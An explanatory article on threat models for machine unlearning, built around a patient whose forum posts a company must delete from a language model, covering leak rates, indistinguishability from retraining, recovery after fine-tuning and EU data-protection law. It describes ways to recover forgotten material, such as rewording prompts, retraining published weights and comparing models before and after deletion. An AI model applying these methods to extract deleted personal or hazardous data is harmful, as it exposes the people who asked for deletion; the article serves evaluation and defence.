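# Honest-compliance and adversarial-recovery threat models in machine unlearning

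## What machine unlearning is and what a threat model specifies

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer holds, or no longer reveals, chosen material from its training data. Research on it grew mainly out of the European "right to be forgotten", under which a person can ask a company to delete their personal data. The research has since spread to copyrighted works and hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Whether unlearning has worked depends on who might try to recover the material.

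Suppose a woman described her illness on a patient forum under her own name. A company collected her posts and trained a language model on them, and she now asks the company to delete them. The company runs an unlearning procedure. An ordinary user then asks the chatbot who she is and gets the reply "I don't know." The company reports success based on responses like this one.

A determined user also rewords the question, asks it in another language, buries it in a longer request, or types the opening of a post and lets the model continue. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note in *Position* that such variations are often enough to bring back content that a model had supposedly forgotten. The attacker does not need to know whom to ask about. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) used a model's answers, along with data that had stayed in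 the training set, to work out which entities the model had unlearned.

If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, someone could download and retrain them. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment of this kind, with hazardous biology in place of a medical history. After unlearning, a model answered 29.9% of four-option questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After further training on five examples, none of them from the material to be forgotten, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before any unlearning. Feng and colleagues warn that some of such a rebound may be new learning rather than recovery.

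The company's plain questions cover only the ordinary user. A test with hostile prompts also covers the determined user, up to the effort the testers put in. Retraining is usually the hardest test to pass, because someone who can change the weights has more freedom than someone who can only type. But passing it doesn't show that an ordinary user can't learn about the woman's illness, because a model that never saw her posts can still answer the plain question correctly if the illness is mentioned in a newspaper article that nobody asked the company to delete.

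### Why a model is not a database

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word of its training text, while the training program adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to reduce the errors. Each post slightly changes many of these numbers, and later texts change them again. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that there is no way to find and delete one training example in a model's parameters as a database administrator would delete a row, because what the model has learned is mixed together across millions or billions of them. Deleting the woman's posts from the company's stored training data is comparatively easy, but it doesn't change the model.

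Some examples leave much stronger traces than others. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe a measure of this, the memorization score. For a training example *i* it is

mem(*i*) = P(model predicts *i* correctly, trained with *i*) − P(model predicts *i* correctly, trained without *i*).

A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high, because no model would label it a chair without training on that example. An ordinary cat photograph scores near zero, because a model can learn to label it correctly from the other cat photographs. A rare diagnosis attached to a private person's name resembles the mislabelled cat, because hardly anything else in the data would lead a model to it.

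The woman's posts are the **forget set**, and the rest of the training data is the **retain set**. The company starts with a **base model** and ends with an **unlearned model**. It judges the unlearned model against a **retrained reference**, the model it would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers often call such retraining the "gold standard", but retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so they look for other methods.

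A forget set can also be a sample of a larger concept or behaviour that a developer wants to remove. Most of the literature calls both this and undoing the influence of particular examples "unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues propose "untraining" for undoing the influence of particular examples, and would keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples illustrate. The woman's request calls for untraining. A company that wants its model to lose a branch of weapons chemistry has a harder problem, because it can collect only a sample of the relevant documents. Its result should be compared with a model trained on none of the relevant documents, including those the company never found. A model can pass a test for one goal without meeting the other. For example, membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data, might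 find no trace of the sampled documents even though the model still knows the chemistry.

### Exact, approximate and heuristic unlearning

*Exact unlearning* gives a model that is statistically identical to the retrained reference. The standard compares distributions rather than single models because training is random, and two runs on the same data in a different order end with slightly different parameters. Full retraining meets this standard by definition. A scheme called SISA requires less computation. It splits the training data into *N* separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their outputs. If the deleted data is confined to one part, only that part's model must be retrained, which takes about 1/*N* of the computation. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Ken Liu, 2024) points out that the algorithm itself proves the deletion, since the other models were never trained on the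 deleted data. But the operator must build the system this way from the start, because an existing large model can't be converted to the scheme afterwards.

*Approximate unlearning*, in the strict sense, changes the base model's parameters and comes with a mathematical bound on how far the result can differ from the retrained reference. Many of the proofs of such bounds apply only to models much simpler than a language model.

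*Heuristic unlearning* has no such bound. A common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set, so that the model gives those passages a lower and lower probability. Other methods train the model to reply that it does not know, or scramble its internal representation of a topic. The operator then tests whether the change seems to have worked. Most of what is called unlearning in large language models is heuristic.

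Papers use these labels differently. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) counts methods without formal guarantees as approximate, while Liu calls many of them "empirical". A supplier's claim of "approximate unlearning" may therefore be supported by a theorem or only by a test score, and a buyer should ask which.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues attribute much of the confusion about unlearning to the use of one name for two goals. **Removal** takes away the influence of training data on the model's parameters, while **suppression** makes certain outputs less likely. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. An operator can suppress outputs by changing the model, or by leaving it unchanged and adding a component around it, such as a filter that checks every answer before the user sees it.

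The filter is the plain case of suppression without removal. It can block every answer that contains the woman's name while the weights stay the same, and whoever downloads the weights leaves the filter behind. (The filter may also need to store her name in order to block it.)

Suppression inside the model is harder to recognise and is often mistaken for removal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, collects the evidence on gradient ascent, a method designed for removal. One study compared a model's internal representations of three kinds of invented facts: some to forget, some to keep, and some the model had never seen. All three came from the same source and had similar representations before unlearning. Afterwards, the kept and never-seen facts were still close together, but the facts to forget formed a cluster far away. If the model had lost those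 facts, their representations should have resembled those of the never-seen ones. The model instead seems to still recognise the material, and this recognition seems to trigger its failure to answer. Consistent with this, the model also failed on an ordinary question when researchers placed it next to a question about forgotten material.

The reverse gap, removal without suppression, comes from generalization. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a company retrains a model without any document that contains a certain phone number, but the new model may still generate it because it has seen many other phone numbers. Or a user types in what is publicly known about the woman, and the model infers her illness from the records of people like her. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tested this by retraining a model. The researchers trained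 a model from scratch, listed passages that it completed word for word, and removed every training sequence that shared a run of words of a set length with those passages. A new model trained from scratch on the remaining data still completed a fraction of the passages word for word. Leftover influence from the deleted sequences cannot explain this, because the new model was never trained on them.

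Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model should still give the information if the retained data also contain it. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of data, and give the separate goal of keeping the model from answering its own name and test. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough in practice, as long as the model no longer reproduces the material "under expected usage conditions". Yoon and colleagues agree that not answering is often sufficient when exposure is the only concern, but not when the influence itself must be removed or the result must survive later changes to the model. Whether suppression is enough therefore depends largely on which conditions of use the operator expects.

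### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a written statement of those conditions. The taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. For unlearning, it helps to split these three categories further into six entries.

A threat model specifies who the attacker is. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes people who supplied training data, people who can request deletions and people who only use the service. One person can be all three. The attacker may be the person who requests a deletion. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), a user has some data deleted, queries the model before and after, and uses the difference to infer whose records remain in the training set. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen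 and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few data points can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions, even if the operator retrains perfectly each time.

The attacker's **goal** may be to recover the text itself (extraction), to restore an unlearned ability, or only to learn whether a record was in the training data (membership inference). Membership inference alone can be enough to harm the woman. Confirming that the training data included her posts on a forum for a particular illness reveals her illness, even if the attacker recovers none of the text.

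A threat model specifies the attacker's **access** to the model. A chatbot's user sees only text. Some interfaces also return probabilities for the possible outputs, which can show an attacker that the right diagnosis ranks second even if the model never prints it. An attacker with the weights can inspect the model's internal activity and edit or retrain the model.

"Black-box" and "white-box" are common shorthand for an attacker's access, but sources define them differently. NIST's black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond what its interface gives, while the one in *Dual-View Inference Attack* knows the model's architecture and the training and unlearning procedures. NIST's white-box attacker has both the model and the training data, whereas *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats white-box attackers with and without the training data as separate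 cases. Stating access and knowledge separately is therefore safer.

The most important **prior knowledge** an attacker can have is part of the forget set and the base model. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), the attacker has the weights of both the base and the unlearned model and at least some of the data to be forgotten. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* instead assumes that the operator takes the base model offline at once. That is plausible for a hosted service but not for an open-weight model, because the operator has published its parameters and nobody can recall the copies. Access to the base model makes a large difference. With both models, the attack in *TRACE* (2026) reconstructed many deleted passages exactly after one heuristic method, and a few even after full retraining.

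The **budget** limits how many questions someone trying to recover the material can ask the model, how much they can retrain it, and how much computing time they can use. A claim that nobody can recover the material is meaningless without a budget, because anyone with unlimited training could teach the model the material again.

The **threshold of success** defines what counts as a recovery, such as one leaked sentence in ten thousand answers or a guess about membership that beats chance by some margin. The operator should set this threshold before testing and can then express it as a formula.

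### Two families and two kinds of honesty

The choices fall into two families. An **honest-compliance threat model** assumes that the operator carries out the deletion and that people use the model normally, with nobody setting out to recover the material. An **adversarial-recovery threat model** assumes that someone will work to get it back. For the woman's request they might look like this:

| Part | Honest compliance | Adversarial recovery |
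|---|---|---|
| Who | Ordinary users of the chatbot | Someone who wants her medical history |
| Goal | None; a user might come across it by accident | To obtain the posts, or confirm that she wrote some |
| Access | Text | Text, probabilities or weights |
| Prior knowledge | Perhaps her name | Perhaps some of the posts, or the base model |
| Budget | A few questions each | A stated number of queries or amount of retraining |
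| The deletion fails if | Normal use reveals the posts more often than an agreed rate | The attacker gets more than the retrained reference would yield |

The adversarial column includes both a patient chatbot user and an engineer with access to the model's weights, and a defence against the user may do nothing against the engineer.

The word "honest" covers two assumptions, that the users are honest and that the operator is, and either can fail while the other holds. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026), which deals with network security, allows for users who send malicious deletion requests or probe the model for its training data, but assumes that the training process and the model's parameters are trustworthy. In the reverse case, the users are honest and the operator is not. The company could add a filter, tell the woman it has removed her posts from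 the model, and serve only well-meaning customers, so that nothing leaks even though what it told her is false.

An operator can also run gradient ascent in good faith and mistake the resulting suppression for removal. Even an operator that has removed the data may be unable to prove it because, as Ken Liu explains, two different datasets can produce the same model. An inspector who sees only the weights therefore cannot establish which data went into them.

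## How to choose the adversary and set the pass mark

An operator should define the threat model before testing, because afterwards it can always choose an adversary that the unlearned model happens to withstand. Six questions settle most of the threat model. The answers determine which of three criteria the unlearned model must meet: an acceptable leak rate in ordinary use, indistinguishability from a retrained model, or resistance to recovery.

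### Questions for choosing the adversary

1. *What harm does the operator fear, and to whom?* Some harms involve no adversary. If a hospital's diagnostic model learned from mislabelled scans, the harm is a wrong diagnosis, and nobody wants the bad labels back. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, point out that a developer who unlearns for accuracy needs no privacy guarantee and can judge the result mainly by the model's accuracy. That developer can skip the other questions. The woman on the patient forum fears exposure, so her case needs them. Deletion can also expose people whose records stay in the data, even after perfect retraining. None of the three criteria protects them, and Cohen and colleagues propose a separate security definition for that purpose.

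2. *Can the harm happen in ordinary use?* A chatbot that mentions the woman's illness when a colleague asks who she is harms her without any attacker. The operator then needs a leak rate, whatever else it adds. It should also record which prompts produced each leak, because Bogen and colleagues note that the legal weight of a leak may depend on whether it took unusual, adversarial use to produce it.

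3. *Who gains from recovery, and how much?* An insurer might pay well for a diagnosis. Hardly anyone will spend a week extracting a novel that costs ten dollars in a shop. The gain gives a rough ceiling for the attacker's budget, though journalists and researchers sometimes spend far more than the material is worth, to show that they can get it.

4. *What access does the deployment give them?* On a hosted chatbot, an attacker can only type, and the operator can limit the number of queries. Once the operator publishes the weights, its output filter no longer counts as a defence. If the public could query the base model before the deletion, the operator should assume that somebody kept the answers.

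5. *Can they get the material elsewhere?* If the woman's posts are still on the forum under her name, an attacker will read them there. Some deletion laws even make an exception for publicly available information, as Bogen and colleagues note. But a model can add something to material that people already have. In one of their examples, a user already has the recipe for a toxic molecule and gets the model to explain the steps that the user doesn't understand. The operator should therefore ask what the model adds to a search engine.

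6. *Is one leak already a failure?* For a diagnosis or a password it usually is. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, argue that a single leaked answer can be catastrophic, and they score a model by the worst of many answers. For a paragraph of an old magazine article, how often the model reproduces it may matter more.

If the harm can happen in ordinary use, the operator sets a maximum leak rate. If someone could benefit just from knowing that a record was in the training data, or if a law requires removal itself, the operator also requires indistinguishability. If someone with the weights or a large supply of queries wants the material itself, the operator also requires resistance to recovery. The woman's case may need all three.

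### A leak rate for ordinary use

The leak rate *p* is the share of answers that reveal the forgotten material when people ask in a specified way. In the woman's case, the company might write a few hundred questions that acquaintances, employers and strangers would plausibly ask about her, sample the chatbot's answers at its normal settings, and require *p* to stay below 0.001.

In a pass mark, the stated way of asking questions matters as much as the maximum leak rate. Suppose a chatbot reveals a woman's illness in one in ten answers to questions that name her, and one question in 100,000 does so. The leak rate over all traffic is one in a million, but anyone who asks about her by name has a 10% chance of finding out.

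Small leak rates also add up. If each answer leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* answers all stay clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So

P(at least one leak in *k* answers) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each answer has a probability *p* = 0.001 of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% over 100 answers, 63% over 1,000 and 99.995% over 10,000. These figures are the same whether one person asks 1,000 times or 1,000 people ask once each. A popular chatbot can therefore leak information through ordinary use that a small service would leak only to a persistent attacker. An attacker still has an advantage, because someone who knows what to look for can raise *p* by rewording the question after each failure. If a company expects a million questions about a celebrity and wants at most a 1% chance of any leak, it needs a *p* of about one in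 a hundred million.

Testing can't confirm a rate as low as one in a hundred million. A model with *p* = 0.001 still has a 37% chance of giving 1,000 clean answers in a row, and the company needs about 3,000 clean answers in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.001. To confirm a rate below one in a hundred million with the same confidence, it would need about 300 million.

Setting the pass mark at zero doesn't help either. A language model uses a function called softmax to turn its scores for the possible next words into probabilities, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that softmax never gives any word a probability of exactly zero. Unlearning methods that work on these probabilities can only move probability elsewhere, and some of it goes to other wordings of the same fact. A filter, or a sampling rule that discards unlikely words, can lower the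 rate further.

The formula also assumes that every question has the same *p*. Suppose one question in ten leaks every time and the other nine never do. The average *p* is 0.1, so the formula gives a 99.5% chance of a leak within 50 answers. But a user who picks one question at random and repeats it 50 times has a 10% chance of seeing a leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues' metric, leak@k, avoids this error by estimating the worst of *k* answers for each question and then averaging over the questions.

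### Indistinguishability from retraining

A model can have a low leak rate while the posts still influence its parameters. To rule that out, the operator can compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference. Because training is random, the comparison is between two probability distributions. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, which reports on a competition with nearly 1,200 teams, define a method as (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *R* of possible models,

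Pr[unlearned model is in *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in *R*] + δ, and

Pr[retrained model is in *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model is in *R*] + δ.

*R* can stand for any property someone might look for, such as "completes the opening of her post correctly". ε limits how many times likelier that property can be after one procedure than after the other, and δ allows a small extra difference in probability. When both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

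The definition is two-sided, so an operator can fail it by forgetting too much as well as too little. If the unlearned model gives the woman's posts a far lower probability than a model never trained on them would, an attacker can infer that the posts were once in the training data. Marino and colleagues call this over-forgetting and note its nickname, the "Streisand effect".

The definition also limits membership inference. Suppose an insurer has the model and a copy of the posts, and wants to know whether the company ever trained on them. The insurer's test has a true-positive rate (TPR), which is how often it answers yes when the company trained on the posts and then unlearned them. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is how often it answers yes when the company never used them. If *R* is the set of models on which the test answers yes, the definition turns into

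TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The table shows what this allows when the false-positive rate is 1% and δ is zero. The last column gives the highest confidence a yes could justify if the insurer started from even odds.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible TPR | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 99% |

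At ε = 5 the formula above would allow more than 100%, so the limit comes from applying the definition in the other direction. A company that advertises ε = 5 promises almost nothing. A large δ is as bad, because with δ = 0.05 the insurer could identify one deletion in twenty with no false alarms.

A different attacker might look at a single unlearned model and try to tell deleted records from records the company never used. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) shows that the (ε, δ) guarantee also limits how much better than guessing this attacker can do.

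Without a proof, an operator can only establish a lower bound on ε. If a test detects 10% of deletions at a false-positive rate of 1%, then with δ at zero, ε is at least ln(10), or about 2.3. A test that detects nothing may just be a poor test, so Triantafillou and colleagues tried many decision rules on each example in the competition and kept the one that best separated unlearned from retrained models.

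In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) took a similar approach with a stronger adversary, who knows the training and unlearning procedures, the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. In each run, they randomly picked half of a pool of data batches, trained on them along with the retain set, unlearned them, and had the adversary use the unlearned model to guess which half they had picked. They found only very small lower bounds on ε for methods with proven guarantees, but the bounds for heuristic methods, including gradient ascent, often exceeded 50 to 60. These values are for whole groups of deleted records, and a single record's ε can be much smaller, but an ε of 50 gives the group no useful guarantee.

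This criterion is mostly impractical for a large language model, because the operator would have to retrain many times to learn the distribution of retrained models. Marino and colleagues note that researchers therefore use substitutes such as accuracy scores and membership inference attacks. Proofs do not yet solve this problem. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, write that the guarantees of most unlearning methods "remain poorly understood" for modern models.

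### Resistance to recovery

The recovery criterion measures what an attacker can get back with a stated budget *b*, such as 10,000 queries or an hour of retraining on one processor. Let *U*(*b*) be the unlearned model's score on questions about the forgotten material after the attack, and *R*(*b*) the retrained reference's score after the same attack. The model passes if

*U*(*b*) − *R*(*b*) ≤ *t*

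for a tolerance *t* that the operator fixed in advance. The reference has to face the same attack because retraining can teach a model the material as well as bring it back.

A second figure is the fraction of the lost performance that the attack regains. With *B*(0) and *U*(0) as the scores of the base model and the unlearned model before any attack, it is

[*U*(*b*) − *U*(0)] / [*B*(0) − *U*(0)].

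In the hazardous-biology experiment that Feng and colleagues cite, this is (62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), or 94%. This figure is easier to obtain than the gap to the reference because it doesn't require retraining a model from scratch, but by itself it can't show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned it anew.

Papers define recovery differently, so their percentages are often not comparable. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) divides the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack by the original model's accuracy after the same attack. That ratio doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 64.4% on four-option questions after the attack, an unlearned model that only guessed would still have a "recovery rate" of 39%.

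Indistinguishability in its full mathematical form would also limit what an attack can recover, because the outcome of an attack is a property of the model. If the retrained reference scores 12% on average after the attack and ε is 0.1, the unlearned model can score at most 13.3% on average, plus δ. This bound holds only if the attacker has the unlearned model alone, without the base model for comparison.

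In practice, operators can usually check only a model's outputs on the unaltered forget set. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found that a model that behaves like a retrained one on those inputs may not do so on deliberately altered ones. Unlearned image classifiers could still recognise slightly altered versions of forgotten pictures when retrained models could not.

### One model, four treatments

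An invented example shows how the criteria come apart. A company has a chatbot that it trained on the woman's posts, and it sets three marks:

- The chatbot may leak in at most one of 10,000 answers to ordinary questions about her.
- An attacker who reads its answers may catch at most 2% of deletions, at a false-positive rate of 1%.
- After an hour of retraining on other medical posts, it may answer at most 3 percentage points more of the questions about her posts than the retrained reference, which answers 12%.

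The company tries four treatments on copies of the model.

| Treatment | Ordinary leaks | Deletions caught from answers | Correct after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train it to refuse questions about her | 0 in 50,000 (pass) | 90% (fail) | 58% (fail) |
| Train it to copy the answers of a model that never saw the posts | 1 in 500 (fail) | 1.5% (pass) | 58% (fail) |
| Scramble its representation of her name | 0 in 50,000 (pass) | 85% (fail) | 11% (pass) |
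| Retrain from scratch without the posts | 1 in 500 (fail) | 1% (pass) | 12% (pass) |

The refusing model leaks nothing, but its refusals show that the company deleted something, and a little further training brings the posts back. The scrambled model has lost the material, but it produces gibberish when her name comes up, which no retrained model does. The copying model is convincing as long as the attacker only reads its answers.

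Full retraining passes the indistinguishability and recovery marks by definition, since it produces the reference. It fails the leak-rate mark because a newspaper article in the retain set mentions her illness, and the copying model inherits this leak. A retrained model can also fail the leak-rate mark by guessing correctly. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested models retrained without the forget set on a standard set of questions about authors. The models gave the right answer about 17% of the time in a single sample, and about 62% of the questions leaked at least once in 128 samples. On a news benchmark, such a model guessed the number of a new bus route, 669, in one of 64 attempts, because the question mentioned that it would replace route 666.

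How broadly the operator defines the forget set also matters. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports that a model retrained with only exact matches removed still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Removing partial matches as well reduced the figure to about 1%, because near-duplicates had contained much of the deleted text.

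An operator that needs a very low leak rate may therefore have to add suppression on top of retraining, which makes the model easier to distinguish from one that was only retrained. Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearning method leaked in about 0.1% of single samples on the questions about authors, compared with 17% for the retrained models. An attacker who asks those questions can use the difference to tell that unlearning took place.

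### How demanding the mark should be

The formulas do not set the numbers, and researchers disagree about how strict those numbers should be. Ken Liu asks whether it might be enough for a model to pretend to have forgotten, as people often do.

Bogen and colleagues argue for a standard of reasonable effort. They doubt that the technology will improve much soon, and they suggest that a regulator could accept a company's best efforts to remove the specified data and suppress related outputs, even if the model still sometimes produces something close. The best argument for this view is that no useful model can meet an absolute standard. A model that generalizes can infer things that were never in its training data. Only deleting the whole model would guarantee that it never reveals the illness, and everyone else who relies on the model would then lose it.

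Legal texts often include similar limits. The EU's AI Act, as Marino and colleagues quote it, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible". In a 2019 case about search results, the EU's highest court required Google to prevent users from reaching certain links "or, at the very least, seriously discourage" them. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) goes further, arguing that a company can satisfy the right to be forgotten by anonymizing personal data, without removing all of its influence. How that right applies to trained models is still unsettled, so a company that relies on this reading takes a legal risk.

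Other researchers think that a claim of forgetting means little until someone has tried to break it. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues that if the information is gone, the model should fail to answer however anyone phrases the question. Its test counts a fact as forgotten only if it appears in none of the model's answers to a set of rephrased questions, and every method it examined scored worse on this test than on a single question. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, likewise conclude that good scores on standard tests don't establish robustness. Maleki and colleagues set the strictest requirement, that nobody should be able to recover any information about the deleted data, because the users asked for complete removal.

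The best argument on this side is that a company that writes its own test can make it too easy. If it alone decides what effort is reasonable, it can run a low-effort unlearning procedure, ask ten ordinary questions and report success. Those questions show how the model responds to people who aren't trying to recover the woman's diagnosis, but she is worried about the one person who is. She can't run the tests herself or take back a leaked diagnosis.

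Both sides already assume an adversary with limited means. Bogen and colleagues expect the law to judge suppression by how difficult it is to extract the information, for example through red teaming, in which hired testers attack the system. Their standard of reasonable effort therefore includes an adversary. *Unlearning That Lasts* measures the worst case over a limited list of phrasings, so its adversary is limited too. The rule "the model should fail however anyone asks" is too strict as an absolute, because even a perfectly retrained model breaks it whenever the retained data contain the fact. The rule becomes fair once the operator compares the model with the retrained reference.

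The size of the adversary's budget and what the operator may say afterwards are still in dispute. A company's reasonable effort bears on whether it deserves a penalty, but doesn't show whether it met the pass mark or whether an insurer could still get the diagnosis. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) calls for more concrete guidelines on judging whether unlearning has worked. Until regulators provide them, the operator has to set the budget itself, and can start from the questions about gain and access. For the woman's posts on a hosted chatbot, the budget could be the number of queries a paying customer can send in a month. If the company publishes the weights, the budget should be at least the amount of retraining that an insurer would pay for.

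## Privacy deletion: protection from whom

The woman who posted on the patient forum may ask for deletion because she never agreed to the company using her posts and wants it to stop. Or she may want to keep her illness from her employer, her insurer and anyone else who goes looking. To stop using the posts, the company removes them from its stored data and from the model. Testing this doesn't require an attacker, because the test is about which data went into the model, and an honest operator knows that. To keep her illness secret, the company first has to decide who might try to discover it and what they can do.

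The same measure can satisfy a person's wish for consent but not her wish for secrecy, or the reverse. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing the model's answers might not be a relevant remedy if the complaint is a lack of consent. In that case, it also may not matter that the model can still infer her illness from data that other people agreed to share. If she wants to keep the illness secret, that inference is the harm she fears.

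### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains the right to be forgotten. The right applies on listed grounds, such as when someone withdraws consent or the company processed the data unlawfully, and has exceptions for purposes such as the public interest and some research. The article mentions neither attackers nor trained models, although machine-learning researchers often assume that it covers trained models.

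Whether the article applies to a model does depend on what an attacker could extract from it. The GDPR protects only information about identifiable people. Under Recital 26, an explanatory note to the law, information is anonymous if nobody can identify the person with "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or by anyone else. A model that is anonymous in this sense contains no personal data to erase, so the company has to assess the risk of identification before it knows whether it must change the model.

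The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI at the request of the Irish regulator. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model qualifies as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone extracts personal data directly from it and the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, "intentionally or not", are both insignificant. The second condition covers ordinary users as well as hostile ones. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so a model with a low average leak rate still fails if one person's diagnosis is easy to obtain.

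How strong an attacker to assume depends on the case. The Board wants regulators to consider the training data, how the company releases the model, what else an attacker might know, the cost and time of an attack, and the available technology. A model open to an unknown number of people may need to resist stronger attacks than a model that only employees can use. Even for a hosted service, the Board wants regulators to consider direct access to the model and its unintended disclosure, as well as attacks through queries.

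The EDPB lists several attacks that a company could test its model against, including membership inference, regurgitation of training data, and model inversion, which infers that data from the model's responses. It adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks covered. Ideally, the company's documentation also includes its threat model. If a regulator can't confirm that the company took effective measures, the regulator can conclude that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

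In its 2019 ruling on search results, the EU's highest court considered a much weaker adversary, someone in the EU who searches for a person's name and may give up when the search becomes difficult. France's regulator, the CNIL, had ordered Google to remove certain links from every version of its search engine worldwide. The court held that Google only had to remove them from the versions for EU member states and deter users there who searched for the person's name from reaching the links. As Bogen and colleagues note, the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete anything from its storage.

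That ruling is the best legal support for suppression, but it doesn't fully apply to a language model. Google was linking to pages that other people had published, whereas the company in the woman's case copied her posts and trained on them itself. Hiding the posts from people who type her name doesn't undo that.

### How the GDPR may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, information would count as personal data only if its current holder can identify the person. Recital 26 counts hackers and insurers as possible adversaries, but under the proposal a company would need to consider only the means it is likely to use itself. A firm that downloads a model and cannot link its contents to anyone might then hold no personal data, even if the woman's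 insurer could extract her diagnosis from the same weights.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the definition would be narrower than the court's case law and could encourage companies to look for loopholes, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

The member states' governments sided with them on this point. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council of the EU agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymised data. The EU institutions must still negotiate the final text, and the existing definition applies until they adopt a new one.

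A different part of the package could increase the number of deletion requests. The Commission wants the GDPR to state that developing AI can be a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules* explains that, in return, people would get an unconditional right to object to the use of their data. Objection is already one of the grounds for erasure under Article 17, so making it easier would give more people a reason to demand deletion. However, *AI* (2026), from the campaign group noyb, argues that the version the governments agreed on creates "massive loopholes for AI".

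### An attacker who has only the new model

An attacker can try to make the unlearned model reproduce the posts, but can also learn from what the model no longer does. Suppose a face-recognition system treats each person as a separate class, and the operator unlearns one woman's class at her request. Someone with photographs of everybody can run them through the system and see who it fails to recognise. Perfect retraining doesn't prevent this, since a model that never saw her face won't recognise it either.

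*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* shows that the attacker may not need the photographs. The attack constructs artificial inputs for each class. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how to adjust an input so that the model assigns it to that class more strongly. An attacker who can only query the model makes random changes, keeps the best candidates and repeats. The inputs for the forgotten class produce an unusual pattern of probabilities, which reveals the class. The attacks often succeeded against five unlearning methods on four standard sets of small images. They apply when an operator unlearns a whole class, which is a much larger change than removing a few posts from a language model.

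### Comparing the model before and after

An observer who has seen the model both before and after a deletion can learn much more. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a sum. Suppose a clinic publishes the exact total of its patients' bills, €1,240,000. One patient has her record deleted, and the clinic publishes a new total of €1,180,000. Neither total alone reveals anyone's bill, but the difference between them shows that hers was €60,000. The clinic still met the usual standard for deletion, because the new total is what it would have been if her record had never been included.

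A trained model leaks in a similar way:

1. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for the records it trains on.
2. An observer who has a copy of a record queries the model and writes down that probability.
3. The operator unlearns some records, and they lose the advantage that training gave them.
4. The observer repeats the query and compares.

With invented but typical numbers, the results could look like this:

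| The record | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Kept | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Never used | 0.60 | 0.61 |

An observer needs both models to identify the deleted record. In the old model's outputs, it looks like the kept record. In the new model's outputs, it looks like the record that was never used, as it should after successful unlearning. An unlearning method that leaves some of the advantage the record gained from training causes a smaller drop between the two models, so a more thorough deletion can be easier to detect.

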